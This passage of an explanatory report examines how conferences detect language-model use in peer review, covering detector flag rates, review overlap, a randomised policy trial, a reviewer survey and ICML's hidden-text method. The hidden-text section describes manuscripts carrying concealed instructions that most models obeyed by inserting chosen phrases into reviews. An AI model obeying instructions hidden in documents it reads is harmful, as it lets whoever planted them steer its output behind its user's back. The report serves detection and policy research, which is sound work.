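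But these rates can't fully explain the ICLR 2027 results. For MELD to flag 62.7% of reviews at its measured rates, models must have generated at least 38% of them, even if reviewers had polished all the others. GigaCheck should then have flagged about 30%, but it flagged 16.8%. At least one detector must behave differently on real reviews than on the test texts, perhaps because reviewers use other models or ask for heavier polishing. MELD may also have trained on some of the old reviews used to set its threshold, which Gusev warns would make the threshold too low and the later flag rates too high.

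Gusev mainly studied whether reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems. The study measures overlap by dividing the number of problems two reviews share by the number in the review that raises fewer. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Two reviews that MELD had flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

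This suggests that MELD's flags reflect more than polished wording. The overlap between pairs of old human reviews rose by only 0.5 points when Gusev had a model polish them, and by 0.9 when the model rewrote them from outlines. High-scoring reviews from before ChatGPT showed no such gap either. Models probably supplied some of the criticisms in the flagged reviews, but the result doesn't show which reviews those were. Gusev says the labels must not be used to support action against an individual reviewer.

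### A randomised trial and an anonymous survey

ICML 2026 provided a chance to compare detectors with what reviewers reported about themselves. Its reviewers worked under either Policy A, the ban on language models, or Policy B, which allowed limited use. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a team that included several of the conference's organisers, randomised part of this assignment in two ways:

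- Authors of 16,877 papers had accepted either policy. The researchers moved a random 1,686 of these papers to the ban, where only reviewers under Policy A could review them. The other 15,191 could have reviewers under either policy.
- Among reviewers willing to follow either policy, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to Policy B. They then compared the two groups' reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each.

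The table shows the results of the comparison between papers.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clearly larger than chance would explain. The comparison between reviewers gave similar results, with scores almost identical and reviews about 200 characters longer under Policy B. In the comparison between papers, area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under Policy B, but adjusting for length halved the difference. They did not rate them higher in the comparison between reviewers.

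Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the trial measures the effect of the rules rather than the effect of using a model. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers. It labelled 48.2% of the reviews as human under the ban and 35.4% under Policy B, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If the ban changed the behaviour of 13% of reviewers, a half-point change in their scores would shift the average by about 0.06, which is within the trial's margin of error. The ban probably changed behaviour more than Pangram could detect, since many polished reviews pass as human. Even so, the trial provides stronger evidence that the choice of policy mattered little than that language models don't influence reviewers' judgement.

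In July 2026, Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using a model anyway. Of the 425 under Policy B, 91.5% reported using one. In the same group, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known where the limits were.

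Another 22.8% of the reviewers under Policy B had a model expand their notes into full text, which the policy didn't explicitly mention. If reviewers at ICLR worked the same way, the 21% must include many reviews based on a person's own points.

The survey's figure of 22.5% is probably too low. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, the researchers excluded those whom the conference had caught breaking the ban, and some respondents may not have admitted using a model. Reviewers with the conference's top award were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%. Pangram labelled 51.8% of the randomised reviews under the ban "AI" or "Mixed". If everyone had answered honestly, the survey should have given the higher figure, because it would also have counted reviewers who used a model only to understand a paper, which Pangram cannot detect from the review's wording. Permitted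 grammar checkers may explain some of Pangram's "Mixed" labels, but its errors on unaided writing seem far too rare to explain the rest of the gap.

### Hidden text in the manuscript

ICML relied on hidden text in the manuscripts, rather than survey answers or fluency scores, to decide whom to punish. Each manuscript file contained an instruction to include two particular phrases in any review, which a person wouldn't normally see but a language model would read. The organisers had chosen the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, so they knew which ones to look for. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

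The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Its main advantage is a guarantee about false accusations that requires no assumptions about how people write. Suppose the organisers pick one phrase per review at random from W candidates, and a human reviewer happens to use v of those candidates. The chance that the chosen phrase is among them is v/W, whatever the reviewer's style or first language. For n human reviews,

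chance of at least one false flag ≤ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / W

If the list had 100,000 candidate phrases and 50,000 human reviews contained 100 in total, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review, called the family-wise error rate, would be at most 0.1%. When the reviews contain too many candidate phrases, the test discards some reviews or common phrases before checking which phrases the organisers chose.

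The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, wouldn't work here. Keeping the overall error rate at 0.1% for 50,000 reviews would require a false positive rate of one in 50 million for each review. A phrase picked from a list of 100,000 can't provide evidence that strong, so the test would flag nothing.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues report in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews* that, in tests on ICLR papers, the best kind of phrase, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of the reviews that models wrote. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their phrase after another model paraphrased them. The test produced no false positives on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2021 and 10,022 from 2024. Those experiments used models from around 2024. Shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, ICML found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the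 time.

ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were subject to the ban. A person checked every case, partly to rule out reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were only mentioning it. The conference deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for having more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted the rest of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, which also affected any co-authors.

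ICML calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, meaning a one in 10,000 chance of making any false accusation across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000 for each text, which would produce about five false accusations across the same reviews. A flag from ICML's method is therefore much stronger evidence against a particular reviewer than a fluency score is. But it doesn't show that a model wrote the whole review, and ICML claimed only that the reviewer had used one at some point when composing it.

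Comparing its results with the other measures from ICML 2026 shows that the method misses most use of language models in exchange for this certainty.

| Measure | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Randomised reviewers' reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" or "Mixed" | 51.8% | 64.6% |

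The phrases appear only if a reviewer gives the manuscript file to a model, the model follows the instruction, and its words reach the review largely unchanged. The method therefore misses reviewers who have a model polish a draft without uploading the paper, and those who ask a model for a paper's weaknesses and then describe them in their own words. ICML acknowledges that the method may catch only the most careless cases, and the hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. Some survey respondents already considered the method obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

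A fluency score can catch many of the reviews that hidden text misses, and an organiser can compute one years after the review was written. Hidden text has to be in place before the reviewer opens the file. It is also little help in detecting machine-written papers, because an editor doesn't control what an author gives to a chatbot.
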